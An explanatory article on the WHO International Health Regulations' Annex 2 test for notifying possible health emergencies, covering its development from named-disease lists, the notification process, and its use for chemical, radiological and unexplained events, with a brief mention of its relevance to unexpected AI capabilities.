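# The WHO test for notifying health emergencies (IHR Annex 2) and its use for unexpected AI capabilities

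## How states report health emergencies to WHO

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding rules on how countries detect, report and contain diseases and other health dangers that could cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, administers them, and its *International health regulations* calls them an "overarching legal framework" for handling such events. Until June 2007, a state had to report only cases of a few named diseases. The current version, which took effect that month, replaced the list with a general test in Annex 2. Officials answer four questions about a suspicious event in their country, and if at least two of the answers are yes, the state must tell WHO.

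Such a test can catch a disease that has no name yet. Rules for artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because developers sometimes find abilities in a model that their own tests and forecasts did not predict and that nobody would have thought to list.

### Binding unless a state objects

The IHR bind WHO's member states by default, whereas most treaties bind a state only after its government signs, its parliament usually approves, and the state formally ratifies. WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states, adopt regulations. Under Article 22, these take effect for every member except those that notify the Director-General, the head of WHO, of a rejection or reservation within a fixed period. A European Union decision on the latest IHR amendments restates this rule.

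The Assembly adopted the current regulations on 23 May 2005 and they entered into force on 15 June 2007, according to Bahrain's Ministry of Health in *International Health Regulations (2005)*. They now bind 197 states, called "States Parties", the newest of which is Palestine. The regulations place duties on states and on WHO, but not directly on the hospital, laboratory or company where a danger first appears, so a government has to use its own law to impose duties on them. The regulations contain no penalty for a state that reports late or fails to report. States that disagree about the rules must try to negotiate. They may also agree to refer the dispute to the Director-General, and they face arbitration only if they have accepted it. In 2024 the Assembly added a committee of all States Parties to help with implementation, with an expressly "non-punitive" mandate.

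That committee is part of a package of amendments that the Assembly adopted on 1 June 2024. The package came into force for most States Parties on 19 September 2025. In *Update from the World Health Organization*, Shideed and Barragán Montes counted 184 States Parties under the amended text and nine under the previous one: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States. Canada has since withdrawn its rejection. The Netherlands also rejected the package. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier change to the timetable for amendments, had a later starting date of 19 September 2026.

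The shorter deadline for rejecting amendments probably explains much of the list. In 2022 the Assembly cut it from eighteen months to ten, which is short for a country whose constitution requires a vote of parliament. Seven of the eleven states that at first rejected the 2024 package gave this as their reason, though one of them, Germany, was no longer on the list when WHO made its count. The other four (Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States) seem to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty, and it is much less clear whether they will eventually accept the package. Opting out is quick and easy, so a government that is unsure can reject an amendment before it has finished deliberating.

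The split has little effect on outbreak reporting, because every State Party, whichever text it follows, must assess events with Annex 2 and notify WHO of those that meet the annex's criteria.

### One report, step by step

Suppose a hospital in a port town admits six dockworkers with high fever and failing kidneys, and laboratory tests for the usual causes come back negative.

Under the regulations this is already an event, defined as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". The second half of the definition covers dangers that have not yet made anyone ill, such as a contaminated shipment. National surveillance is responsible for noticing that the six cases belong together. If the hospital treats the men one by one and no one compares the charts, the cases will not be assessed as a group or reported to WHO. Each State Party must build "core capacities",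 the staff and systems to detect, assess and report events, at local, intermediate and national level. It has five years to do so from the day the regulations take effect for it, and it can ask for extensions.

Officials then use the Annex 2 test to assess, from what they know, whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk of international spread or of restrictions on travel and trade. In the port town, the cause is unknown and the patients work around ships, so officials could easily answer yes to two of these questions. Officials who know too little to complete the test can consult WHO in confidence instead.

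A state notifies WHO of an event that meets the test through a single office, the National Focal Point. WHO stresses in *National IHR Focal Points* that this is an office, not a person, because someone must be reachable there at all times. The office sends notifications, answers WHO's questions and passes WHO's advice to the parts of government that need it. It need not assess events itself; the government may give that task to its epidemiologists or anyone else it chooses. Under the 2024 amendments, each state must also have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the regulations are carried out within the country. One body may hold both roles.

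Being reachable is the easier part of a focal point's job. In 2017 WHO had round-the-clock contact details for 98% of focal points, but about a fifth of the staff with primary responsibility changed every year. A committee that reviewed how the regulations worked during the Ebola outbreak wanted focal points to have experienced staff and enough authority to reach senior officials in and beyond the health ministry. Without that authority, a focal point can meet the rule on availability and still be of little use, because it may have to wait days for a minister's approval.

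Within 24 hours of the assessment, the focal point sends the notification, which is the state's formal report of an event that may amount to an international emergency. It goes to a WHO Contact Point, and each of WHO's six regional offices has one. The report must also cover any health measures the state has taken in response. After that, the state must keep sending WHO further details as they become available, including laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and conditions that affect the spread.

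WHO then checks and assesses the event and offers help. As a rule, it may not make a state's notification generally available to other countries until a further condition is met, such as confirmed international spread or the affected state lacking the capacity to stop it. WHO shares alerts through the Event Information Site, a password-protected website where the focal points can also find one another.

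WHO also takes account of reports from sources other than notifications by governments. When one of these reports points to a possible emergency, WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it. If a sailor from the port town falls ill in a neighbouring country, that country should, as far as practicable, report the imported case to WHO. A government that decides to say nothing about its dockworkers may therefore still have to answer questions about them.

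Many events could end at this point, with a cause identified and the patients recovering. But if clusters of the same fever appear in two more countries, the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that creates a health risk for other states through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response.

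The Director-General first discusses a preliminary view with the affected government. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee, a panel of experts convened for that event, what measures to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee gives its view on whether there is an emergency. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. The state may present its case to the committee but cannot ask for a postponement to do so. The committee's role is advisory, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

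After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening departing travellers or inspecting cargo. These are not binding on states and expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Under the 2024 amendments, the Director-General must also decide whether the emergency is a "pandemic emergency". This higher level applies only to communicable diseases that, broadly, are spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or are at high risk of doing so. It is unclear what declaring a pandemic emergency would mean for states that have rejected the amendments.

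### Two decisions with two thresholds

Notifying WHO of an event is separate from declaring an emergency. The state decides whether the event "may constitute" an international emergency, while the Director-General decides whether it is one. A government that notifies WHO of the dockworkers' fever does not concede anything by doing so, and it has no power to declare an international emergency itself. The Director-General must consult the government but does not need its consent to declare one.

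Annex 2 is used in both decisions, which adds to the confusion between them. A state must notify WHO if it answers yes to two of the Annex 2 questions, whatever its minister thinks of the event. The Director-General considers Annex 2 along with four other things: the information from the state, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health, of spread and of interference with traffic. An event can clearly meet the Annex 2 test and still fall far short of an emergency.

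The first threshold has to be lower because officials know little when they apply it. In the first week of the fever, the official assessing it knows of six patients in one hospital and can only guess whether the disease passes between people or has already left on a ship. If the state had to be sure of an international emergency before reporting, other countries would get the report after the weeks when it would have been most useful.

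A state also does less harm by reporting an event that turns out to be harmless than by failing to report a dangerous one. In the first case, WHO spends some staff time and closes the file, usually before the information has spread far. In the second, WHO has nothing to assess unless a rumour or another country supplies the information. The state's decision is therefore a coarse first screen, and the Director-General's decision is a finer second one that can only consider what the first lets through. A demanding standard makes sense for declaring an emergency because a mistaken declaration is public at once, can carry advice that affects travellers and trade, and can cause losses, such as a missed tourist season, that a later correction will not reverse.

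Governments may still fear the consequences of notifying WHO, however. News of an outbreak can get out, and the regulations allow other states, under certain conditions, to impose health measures beyond those that WHO recommends. A country that depends on tourism or food exports will have this in mind when it answers the Annex 2 questions. Because the legal threshold is low, a government can't excuse its silence by saying that nobody had proved an emergency, but it has the same motive to stay silent.

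There is also no official alert between the two levels. During the negotiations that ended in 2024, member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", which would have covered events that need WHO's recommendations but are not international emergencies. An event is either a PHEIC or not, even if the evidence about it has built up gradually over weeks.

### Sensitivity and specificity

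The first decision is a screen, so the two usual measures of a screening test apply to it. Sensitivity is the share of notifiable events that the assessors flag, and specificity is the share of non-notifiable events that they leave out. An office that notified WHO of every event it examined would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and an office that never notified WHO would have the reverse.

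In a hypothetical country, officials examine 200 events in a year, of which 20 meet the Annex 2 criteria and 180 do not. The table compares what happens if the officials are fairly strict with what happens if they report whenever they are in doubt.

| | Strict officials | Officials who report when in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Notifiable events that they flag, out of 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Other events that they flag, out of 180 | 27 | 63 |
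| Sensitivity | 18/20 = 90% | 20/20 = 100% |
| Specificity | 153/180 = 85% | 117/180 = 65% |
| Notifications that WHO receives | 45 | 83 |

The second group catches two events that the first group missed, but sends 36 more needless reports. Whether that is better overall depends on what the two events were and how many reports WHO can handle properly. Catching the dockworkers' fever would justify 36 wasted assessments. But if all 197 States Parties behaved like the second group, WHO would receive over 7,000 more needless reports a year than it would from strict officials, and its staff might well overlook a report that mattered.

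Even with the strict officials, fewer than half of the notifications (18 of 45) concern events that meet the criteria, despite a specificity of 85%. Non-notifiable events outnumber notifiable ones by nine to one, so wrongly reporting even a small share of them produces more notifications than correctly reporting most of the notifiable ones. This effect is stronger when the events a reporting rule is meant to catch are rarer.

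Both measures assume that someone knows the right answer for each event. In WHO's online tutorials on Annex 2, users judge a series of events and then receive an expert panel's feedback. The right answer depends on the criteria for notification, not on how the event turns out. If the dockworkers turn out to have inhaled a solvent from a leaking container, and the Director-General never declares an emergency, a notification made in the first week on two well-founded yes answers was still correct.

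## From a list of diseases to a general test, 1951 to 2005

For more than a century, governments decided what to report to one another by naming diseases. The convention that European states agreed in Venice in 1892 covered only cholera, and another in 1897 dealt with plague. WHO's member states used the same method in 1951, when they adopted the International Sanitary Regulations, the forerunner of the IHR.

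A list of diseases is a simple trigger for notification. After a doctor or laboratory confirms a diagnosis, an official checks whether the disease is on the list. If it is, the state must notify WHO. Nobody has to judge how dangerous the outbreak is or whether it might cross a border, so two officials in different countries with the same laboratory result will reach the same answer. If a government is later found to have concealed a case of plague, it clearly broke the rules.

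The diagnosis also limited what other countries could do. The old regulations set out the maximum measures that a state could apply to travellers, ships and goods from an infected area. According to WHO's *Global Crises* (2002), a paper on the planned revision, the regulations set a maximum because other countries would otherwise be likely to overreact, at great cost to the affected state. When a state confirmed a case of cholera, it had to report it to WHO, and other countries were supposed to keep their precautions within these limits.

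Such a trigger is weak because it depends on a diagnosis. Under the old rules, the country would have had no duty to report the undiagnosed illness among the dockworkers in the port town, however many of them died.

### Six diseases, then four, then three

The 1951 regulations named six "quarantinable" diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, louse-borne typhus and louse-borne relapsing fever. *Disease Diplomacy* (Davies, Kamradt-Scott and Rushton, 2015), a history of the 2005 revision, explains that these six were highly contagious, caused widespread suffering and disrupted international trade. In 1969 the World Health Assembly renamed the regulations and cut the list to four, removing the two louse-borne diseases because insecticides and antibiotics could by then control them. Smallpox came off the list in 1981, after its eradication, leaving cholera, plague and yellow fever.

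Each of these deletions made sense on its own. But scientists had identified Marburg virus in 1967, Ebola in 1976 and AIDS in 1981, the year the list shrank to three, and the Assembly added none of them. By the late 1980s, a state had to tell WHO about a single case of cholera but not about a large outbreak of a new and deadly disease.

Davies and colleagues point out that the three remaining diseases had also largely disappeared from rich countries. The duty to report therefore fell mostly on poorer countries, and a wealthy government could comply for years without reporting anything to WHO.

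The list could also be too broad. In 2002 WHO argued that a case of a named disease is not always a danger to other countries. The danger depends largely on where and when the case occurs, how large the outbreak is, how close it is to a border or an airport, and how and how fast the disease spreads. A few cases of cholera in a remote district where the disease returns every year are less of a danger than a few cases beside an international airport, but the list treated them alike. In screening terms, the list had poor specificity for the diseases it named, as well as no sensitivity to new ones.

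### Why governments kept quiet

Davies and colleagues describe non-reporting as common practice even for the diseases on the list, especially among governments with many cases. These governments feared embargoes on their people and goods, and some worried about their prestige. WHO could not force governments to report, and it could not act on information about an outbreak until the government concerned had formally reported and verified it.

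The regulations also gave governments no way to report privately. WHO automatically published notified cases of cholera, plague and yellow fever in its bulletin, the *Weekly Epidemiological Record*. A government that notified WHO therefore also informed every trading partner, perhaps before it knew how serious the outbreak was.

Two outbreaks in the 1990s showed how much such an announcement could cost a country. After Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, other countries restricted imports of its fish and other food, and tourists stayed away. Common estimates of the damage run to hundreds of millions of dollars. When plague broke out in India in 1994, WHO put India's losses at about US$1.7 billion and added that other countries had spent millions on unnecessary countermeasures before the scale of the outbreak was clear. WHO didn't explain how it reached the US$1.7 billion figure and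 was arguing for new rules at the time, so the figure is safest read as an order of magnitude.

Writers often cite Peru and India to explain why states hid outbreaks. Both cases show what happened to countries whose outbreaks became known, and a health minister elsewhere who watched them would have seen a reason to hide an outbreak. Neither is a good example of a country hiding one. It is much harder to say how many outbreaks governments concealed, because a successfully concealed outbreak does not appear in WHO's records.

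The two cases also show that the bargain behind the old regulations had broken down. A state was supposed to report and, in return, face only the measures the regulations allowed. But its neighbours and trading partners imposed embargoes that went well beyond those measures, sometimes only because they perceived a risk. WHO admitted in 2002 that states would probably ignore the duty to report if its system could not limit trade and tourism losses to what public health required.

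Replacing the list with a general test would not remove this fear, and it would give governments more kinds of event to leave unreported. WHO therefore proposed other measures alongside the test, including confidential provisional reports, the use of information from unofficial sources, and advice to other countries tailored to each outbreak.

### Reporting symptoms instead of diseases

In May 1995 the World Health Assembly passed resolution WHA48.7, which started the revision of the regulations. Besides the outbreaks in Latin America and India, member states had in mind an outbreak of Ebola in Zaire and the possible use of biological and chemical weapons.

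The problems with the list were fairly clear, but it was much less clear what should replace it. WHO's *Global health security* (2001), a report to the organisation's Executive Board, described the main difficulties. The new system had to be sensitive enough to pick up new and re-emerging dangers, but bring in only those of urgent international importance. It also had to spare countries the stigma and economic harm that false reports from other sources could cause. A rule that is good at picking up new dangers will tend to do badly on the other two requirements.

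As a first solution, a meeting of international experts decided in December 1995 that states should report syndromes, which are groups of symptoms that occur together. A nurse who doesn't know which virus a patient has can still see that the patient is bleeding and has a high fever. A rule based on syndromes would therefore work in places with no laboratory and for diseases that no laboratory could yet identify.

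WHO settled on five syndromes: acute haemorrhagic fever, acute respiratory syndrome, acute diarrhoeal syndrome, acute jaundice and acute neurological syndrome. The 2011 review *Redefining syndromic surveillance* reproduces this list from the WHO text. States were also to report any other syndrome of severe illness. In every case, the duty applied only if the outbreak was "of urgent international public health importance".

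WHO ran a pilot study from October 1997 to March 1999. According to its 2001 report, 22 countries from all of its regions took part, while its 2002 paper gives the number as 21. WHO sent member states a preliminary draft of new regulations in January 1998, while the pilot was still running.

WHO abandoned the idea after the trial, concluding that syndromic reporting was valuable within a country but unsuitable for international regulations. Its two main reasons were that the countries in the pilot had found syndromes difficult to report and that syndromes could not be linked to preset rules for controlling the spread of disease.

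WHO did not describe the reporting difficulties in its 2001 paper, but some are easy to imagine. Acute diarrhoea is common in most clinics, so health workers have to decide which cases to report. The dockworkers' illness, fever with kidney failure, does not clearly belong to any of the five groups, so officials would have had to report it under the provision for other severe illness.

The other reason comes from the list's two jobs, which were to trigger notification and to fix control measures in advance. When cholera was diagnosed, other countries knew which precautions made sense, such as attention to water and food. A report of acute diarrhoea could mean cholera or a bad batch of shellfish, and no single set of precautions suits both. It was hard to see how WHO could keep fixed measures with a trigger that worked without a diagnosis, so it eventually gave them up and proposed to recommend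 measures for each emergency as it arose.

The syndromic scheme had also left its most important phrase, "urgent international importance", undefined. The decision tree that followed was an attempt to give officials a way to tell whether an outbreak met that description.

### The decision tree

WHO had meanwhile gained experience of judging outbreaks without relying on the list of cholera, plague and yellow fever. From 1996 it built a system to collect reports of possible outbreaks from laboratories, the media and electronic discussion groups, and to check them confidentially with the governments concerned. By January 2001 it had investigated 745 reports.

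In the same month, WHO told its Executive Board that it was working on a decision tree to help a country decide whether a risk was of urgent international importance and, if so, which measures to apply. WHO did not rule out a list of diseases, but saw it only as "a supplementary guide".

A year later WHO made the case against lists more sharply, writing that in a world of new and returning diseases, "any disease list could become obsolete the day after it was printed". This is a strong argument against using a list alone, but a weaker one against having a list at all, since a new disease does not make smallpox any less dangerous. WHO acknowledged in the same passage that there would still be specific diseases of concern.

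The criteria came largely from Sweden. In May 2001 WHO commissioned the Swedish Institute for Infectious Disease Control to define what should count as an emergency of international concern. At the end of January 2002 an expert meeting organised a long list of possible criteria into the basis of a practical tool, which WHO received at the end of March. The draft's four decision points were seriousness, unexpectedness, capacity for international spread, and international restrictions, and they correspond to the four questions that officials answer today.

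An early flowchart, the *Proposed draft decision instrument for assessment of public health emergencies*, named no diseases. Officials went through the four questions in order and ended either at an instruction to notify or at a box for events "not notified at this stage", which they were to reassess if they learned more.

The questions had twelve supporting indicators between them, and a yes to any one indicator was enough for a yes to its question. An event was unusual or unexpected, for example, if its cause was unknown, if a known disease was behaving strangely, or if someone had released a dangerous agent on purpose or by accident. The dockworkers' fever would have counted as unusual or unexpected simply because its cause was unknown. Under the old list, the lack of a diagnosis would have meant that the fever did not have to be reported.

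In a similar reversal, the draft's question about restrictions made the likelihood of a trade ban a reason to notify WHO. Its indicators included a suspect food that the country had exported, an event in an area with international tourism, and a high degree of attention from foreign media, all circumstances in which a government would most want to say nothing.

WHO then began testing the prototype with people who might have to use it. The *Work sheet on the International Health Regulations revision proposals*, from about 2003, asked groups to advise an imaginary focal point on several outbreaks. In one, cholera is endemic in the country, with an average of 120 cases and about five deaths a year. There have been 75 cases and three deaths in the first three months of this year, all in a remote rural area. The country exports little, mostly to neighbours that also have cholera.

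Under the list, the state would have had to report the cholera automatically, but under the draft test the group had to discuss whether to report it. Seventy-five cases in a quarter is two and a half times the average rate, which suggests a serious event, but the disease is seasonal and these may be months when cases usually rise. The outbreak is far from any border crossing that the scenario mentions, and the trading partners have little reason to impose a ban. A group could reasonably decide not to notify WHO.

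In another scenario, seven people had food poisoning from a notorious kebab stand beside a hotel, and some visiting businessmen had eaten there just before flying home. In a third, a traveller had come back with a mosquito-borne virus, and a second person, who had not travelled, then fell ill with it. The organisers asked the groups whether the tool was simple to apply, whether it helped them agree, and whether its result matched what they thought they should report. Nobody had needed to ask whether officials would agree on what the old list of three diseases meant, and WHO was giving up that clarity. British researchers tested a later draft on officials in 2004.

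### What SARS changed

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in late 2002 and spread to more than two dozen countries within months. It was the kind of disease WHO had warned about earlier that year. SARS was not on the list, so the regulations did not oblige China to report it.

Whelan (2008), the Irish diplomat who chaired the final negotiations, writes in *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* that discussions on revising the regulations had gone on for years before SARS made them urgent. A single case was enough to damage a city's commerce as well as its health. Governments also saw that a country with excellent surveillance still depended on the surveillance of every country it traded with. Whelan recalls no sustainable argument against that view, even though cooperation through international bodies was becoming less popular at the time.

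In May 2003, during the SARS outbreak, the World Health Assembly set up a working group, open to all member states, to finish revising the IHR by May 2005. In the same resolution, it asked the Director-General to take account of reports from unofficial sources. WHO had been proposing this since 2001 because news of an outbreak often reached the public before a government had notified anyone. SARS made the proposal much easier for states to accept.

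The test predates SARS, however. Its four decision points date from the first months of 2002, before anyone had heard of the disease. Security officials had also taken an interest before the outbreak. In March 2002, WHO showed a preliminary version of the tool to representatives of the G7 countries at a London meeting about the deliberate use of biological agents. The outbreak did not put the revision ahead of schedule, since the 2001 plan was to put a text before the Assembly by May 2004. Without SARS, the same draft might well have existed but circulated for several more years.

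### The return of named diseases

WHO sent member states a full working paper in January 2004 and held regional consultations on it between March and July. WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004) records that states generally accepted the decision instrument, but many wanted to add a list of specific diseases. They disagreed about whether the list should be binding or only indicative, and one suggestion was for a special committee to recommend the diseases and review them periodically. Other states were content with the instrument apart from minor adjustments.

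WHO's summary does not identify the states on either side or give their reasons. In April 2005 a French foreign ministry official told the US embassy in Paris that France had held strong views on Annex 2 and the list of notifiable diseases, which states had discussed in February. The embassy's cable, which the New Zealand news site Scoop published as *Cablegate*, does not describe those views, so it is unclear whether France supported or opposed a list.

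The draft that WHO produced after the consultations contained two lists. WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), the text that Whelan put forward as chair that January, kept the draft's Annex 2 unchanged. Officials using the flowchart now had to check whether the event involved a notifiable disease before they reached the four questions. If it did, they had to notify WHO of even a single diagnosed case. A separate list named nine diseases that officials always had to put through the four questions, because these had proved able to cause serious harm and might spread quickly between countries.

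Whelan did not change Annex 2 because the negotiators had agreed to send it to a group of experts. The group met in Geneva on 17 and 18 February 2005, under Preben Aavitsland of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Member states had nominated 22 people from all six WHO regions, and two could not attend. The group's members included Johan Giesecke of the Swedish institute that had developed the criteria. The group's report, WHO's *Instrumento de decisión para la evaluación y notificación de eventos* (2005) in its Spanish version, contains a redrawn flowchart, which the table compares with the earlier drafts.

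| Draft | Supporting questions | Diseases a state must always notify | Diseases a state must always assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early flowchart | 12 | None | None |
| September 2004, unchanged in January 2005 | 11 | Smallpox, SARS, and polio in an area that had eradicated it | Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola, Lassa fever, Marburg disease, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, inhalational anthrax, Nipah virus infection |
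| Expert group, February 2005 | 11 | Smallpox, SARS, polio from wild poliovirus, influenza with pandemic potential | Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers (Ebola, Lassa, Marburg), and other diseases of special national or regional concern |

The four questions remained through all of these changes, although some of the evidence used to answer them changed. In the early flowchart, the failure of a drug or vaccine was a sign that an event was unusual, but by September 2004 it was a sign that the event was serious. High media attention became a narrower question about whether foreign officials or international media had asked for more information. The 2004 draft also stated explicitly that a state had to notify WHO if it answered yes to any two of the four questions.

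The experts made a more important change to the logic of the list. In the January draft, the question about notifiable diseases came before the test and was separate from it. A case of smallpox was notifiable because the annex declared it of international concern. The experts removed that question and placed the two lists inside the flowchart, on either side of the general test. They also gave a new reason why states must always notify certain diseases, which was that every case has a serious impact on public health and is unusual or unexpected. Those are two of the test's four criteria, and meeting two is enough to require notification. A state that finds a case of smallpox therefore notifies it without going through the test's questions.

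The group also changed the other list, which no longer named three of the nine diseases. It added an open category for diseases of special national or regional concern, with dengue and West Nile fever among the examples. This made the list less likely to go out of date but left officials less certain about what was on it.

The result gave something to each side in the 2004 dispute. States that wanted a binding list got one, with four diseases on it. The longer list obliges a state only to make an assessment, which is close to what supporters of an indicative list had asked for. States that were happy with the decision instrument kept it as the rule for everything else. The records do not show that anyone designed the compromise in these terms, but the dispute seems to have ended there. According to Whelan, the issues left for the last session in May concerned outbreaks that do not occur naturally,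 health measures beyond WHO's recommendations, and the rules on reservations and entry into force. The French official likewise said that states had discussed the list earlier.

The 2005 regulations name diseases again, despite WHO's argument of 2002, but the new lists do a different job from the old one. Before 2005, states had to notify only the diseases on the list. The new lists set a minimum, and the four questions cover anything not on them. The reasons for having lists are mostly practical. An official who has a confirmed case of smallpox does not have to spend time discussing whether it is unexpected, and a minister who would prefer to wait has less room to argue. States no longer always have to notify the three diseases that once made up the whole list. Cholera, yellow fever and the pneumonic form of plague now go through the four questions.

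The adopted Annex 2 follows the experts' layout closely, with some changes of wording. WHO had blamed the decay of the old regulations partly on the lack of any compulsory review. The experts asked WHO to review the new instrument every two or three years, particularly the named diseases, since even a short list can become outdated. The final regulations are looser, requiring WHO to study periodically how Annex 2 is working and to begin the first study within a year of the regulations taking effect, but setting no interval for later studies.

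## Which events must be assessed: infections, chemicals, radiation and unknown causes

Annex 2 applies to health events of any origin, not only infections. Article 1 of the regulations defines a disease as "an illness or medical condition, irrespective of origin or source ...". An event is either disease itself or anything that creates "a potential for disease". Lead poisoning and radiation sickness are therefore diseases, like cholera, and a leaking reactor or a warehouse full of poisoned medicine is an event even before anyone falls ill. Public health officials call rules of this kind "all-hazards".

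A declared emergency requires a risk of "international spread of disease". If poisoning counts as a disease, it can spread without contagion, for example in a cargo of milk powder or on the wind. The regulations define contamination to include toxic matter, and their reporting rules cover contaminated goods that cross borders as well as infected people.

This wording came late in the negotiation. The chair's draft that WHO circulated in January 2005 put the definition of disease in square brackets, which usually meant that states had not agreed on it. That version covered human or animal illness "caused by biological, chemical or radionuclear sources". The final text replaces the list of sources with "irrespective of origin or source", so officials do not have to classify an illness by source before the regulations apply.

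Taken literally, the definition also covers heart disease and broken legs, and no health ministry could assess every case with the Annex 2 flowchart. WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)*, a briefing for governments, limits the duty to assess to events that may meet at least one of the four Annex 2 criteria. Annex 1 of the regulations adds a filter at the regional level, where officials must report an event to the national level if it is urgent. An event is urgent if it has a serious impact on health, or if it is unusual or unexpected and has high potential for spread.

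### Events with no known cause

The middle box of the Annex 2 flowchart, between the two lists of named diseases, covers any other event of potential international concern, "including those of unknown causes or sources". WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, the January 2005 draft of the annex, includes a note that states should use the instrument whatever the cause of an event ("irrespective of etiology").

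A state therefore cannot delay the assessment because laboratory tests are unfinished. The dockworkers' fever is an event whether its cause is a bacterium in rat urine or a solvent in a container. If the rule covered only infections, officials would first have to establish that the illness was infectious, which may be the hardest question they face.

The 2024 amendments made this part of the annex more specific by naming clusters of severe acute respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause" (text reprinted in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). The middle box already covered such clusters, so the main effect of the addition is that a government that finds several unexplained cases of pneumonia in one city can no longer say the annex does not mention them.

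### Accidents and attacks

An accidental release raises no special legal difficulty because the definitions apply regardless of origin. Negotiators found deliberate releases much harder to deal with. According to Whelan, the dispute was partly about the weakness of arms control agreements, particularly the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate to check that states comply. If states had to send WHO evidence of a suspected attack, WHO, a health agency, might end up doing some of that checking.

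In December 2004 a panel outside the talks, advising the UN Secretary-General, made this more awkward by suggesting that the Security Council work with WHO on suspicious outbreaks, send its own experts and make compliance compulsory. Whelan was trying to persuade more than 190 countries to accept binding rules voluntarily, and she found the threat of Security Council action "problematic". WHO's side explained the difficulty to officials in New York, and in March 2005 the Secretary-General used his own reform proposals to call on states to agree the revised regulations that May.

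The chair's draft contained a separate, bracketed article on intentional releases. Article 7 of the adopted regulations took its place.

| | Draft article, January 2005 | Article 7 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Evidence of an intentional release of a biological, chemical or radionuclear agent | Evidence of an unexpected or unusual public health event, irrespective of origin or source, that may constitute an international emergency |
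| What the state must give WHO | All relevant public health information, materials and samples | All relevant public health information |
| Stated exception | Must be consistent with security and law enforcement requirements | None |

States that disliked the draft got the word "intentional" and the duty to hand over samples removed. The resulting Article 7 still applies to attacks, as other states wanted, although it doesn't name them, and it makes no exception for national security. It also says that the ordinary duty to notify applies in full. In practice it adds little to that duty, and its main value was probably that both sides could accept it.

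The vaguer trigger in Article 7 is also easier to use. In 1984 members of a religious sect in Oregon put salmonella on restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Investigators took about a year to establish that the contamination was deliberate. Until then, a state would have had no evidence of an intentional release to report under the draft article. Under Article 7 it would only have to recognise that the outbreak was unusual and might be of international concern, and would not have to accuse anyone.

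The disagreement continued after the negotiations ended. When the United States accepted the regulations, it declared its understanding that states must notify potential emergencies whether a release is natural, accidental or deliberate. Iran objected, saying that most states in the talks had "categorically rejected" putting that interpretation into the text because they wanted to avoid confusion and duplication with other organisations. The American reading fits the text better, because "irrespective of origin or source" seems to include attacks. Iran's account helps explain why the regulations don't explicitly mention deliberate releases.

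### When another organisation is also responsible

Radiation accidents already had a reporting system under a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states agreed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The convention requires a country whose accident may send radioactive material across a border to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that could be affected.

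The regulations do not change that duty, but they require WHO to pass on a notification to the IAEA immediately if it falls within the IAEA's competence. The negotiators added this requirement between the January 2005 draft and adoption, and the 2024 amendments extended it to other intergovernmental organisations. Under Article 14, WHO must coordinate with an organisation that has the main responsibility for an event, but it may still give its own advice and help. Nothing in these provisions releases the affected state from notifying WHO.

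National food authorities can warn one another about contaminated or otherwise unsafe food through the International Food Safety Authorities Network (INFOSAN), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Taking part is voluntary, and a message to INFOSAN is not a notification under the regulations. WHO has a separate system through which medicines regulators report substandard and falsified products.

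These channels are useful because they reach people who understand reactors, food or drugs. But they also make it easier for a report to miss the National Focal Point, which is usually in or near the health ministry. A food inspector who has alerted INFOSAN may reasonably think that WHO now knows, even though the focal point has neither heard about the event nor assessed it. The regulations make the focal point responsible for gathering information from other parts of government, but it depends on them to respond.

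### Three events without an infection

**Melamine in milk, 2008.** Suppliers in China added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to watered-down milk to make its protein content look higher, because common tests estimate protein from nitrogen. It caused kidney stones in infants. The dairy company Sanlu had received complaints since late 2007, and in July 2008 doctors in Gansu province reported an unusual number of babies with stones. Sanlu's part-owner, the New Zealand dairy company Fonterra, learned of the contamination on 2 August and pressed for a public recall. Local officials in Sanlu's home city also knew by then, but did not tell the provincial government until 9 September. New Zealand's government raised the matter with Beijing at about the same time, and China's health ministry made the contamination public on 11 September. WHO then used INFOSAN to keep other countries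 informed as contaminated products turned up abroad. About 300,000 children fell ill and six died.

The definitions would have covered the melamine poisonings from July at the latest. Babies very rarely get kidney stones, so a cluster of cases was a manifestation of disease and plainly unusual, even before anyone had found melamine. The long delay happened because a company and a city government kept quiet, so a broader definition would not have helped. Fonterra had no duty to tell WHO, because the regulations bind only states.

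On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japanese authorities told the IAEA the same day that they had declared a heightened state of alert there. Nobody was ill from radiation, so this met only the second half of the IHR definition of an event: an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. An explosion wrecked one reactor building the next day. On 19 March the government announced it had found radioactive iodine above the permitted level in milk and spinach, so food authorities and INFOSAN also became involved. More than fifty countries and territories eventually restricted Japanese food.

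In this case the specialised channel was quick, and the first warning did not depend on a health official completing Annex 2. WHO contributed more by assessing the consequences for health, including in a risk assessment published in 2013. The case suggests that the regulations matter less for raising the alarm when another body has its own treaty, instruments and round-the-clock staff, but few other hazards are covered by a comparable body.

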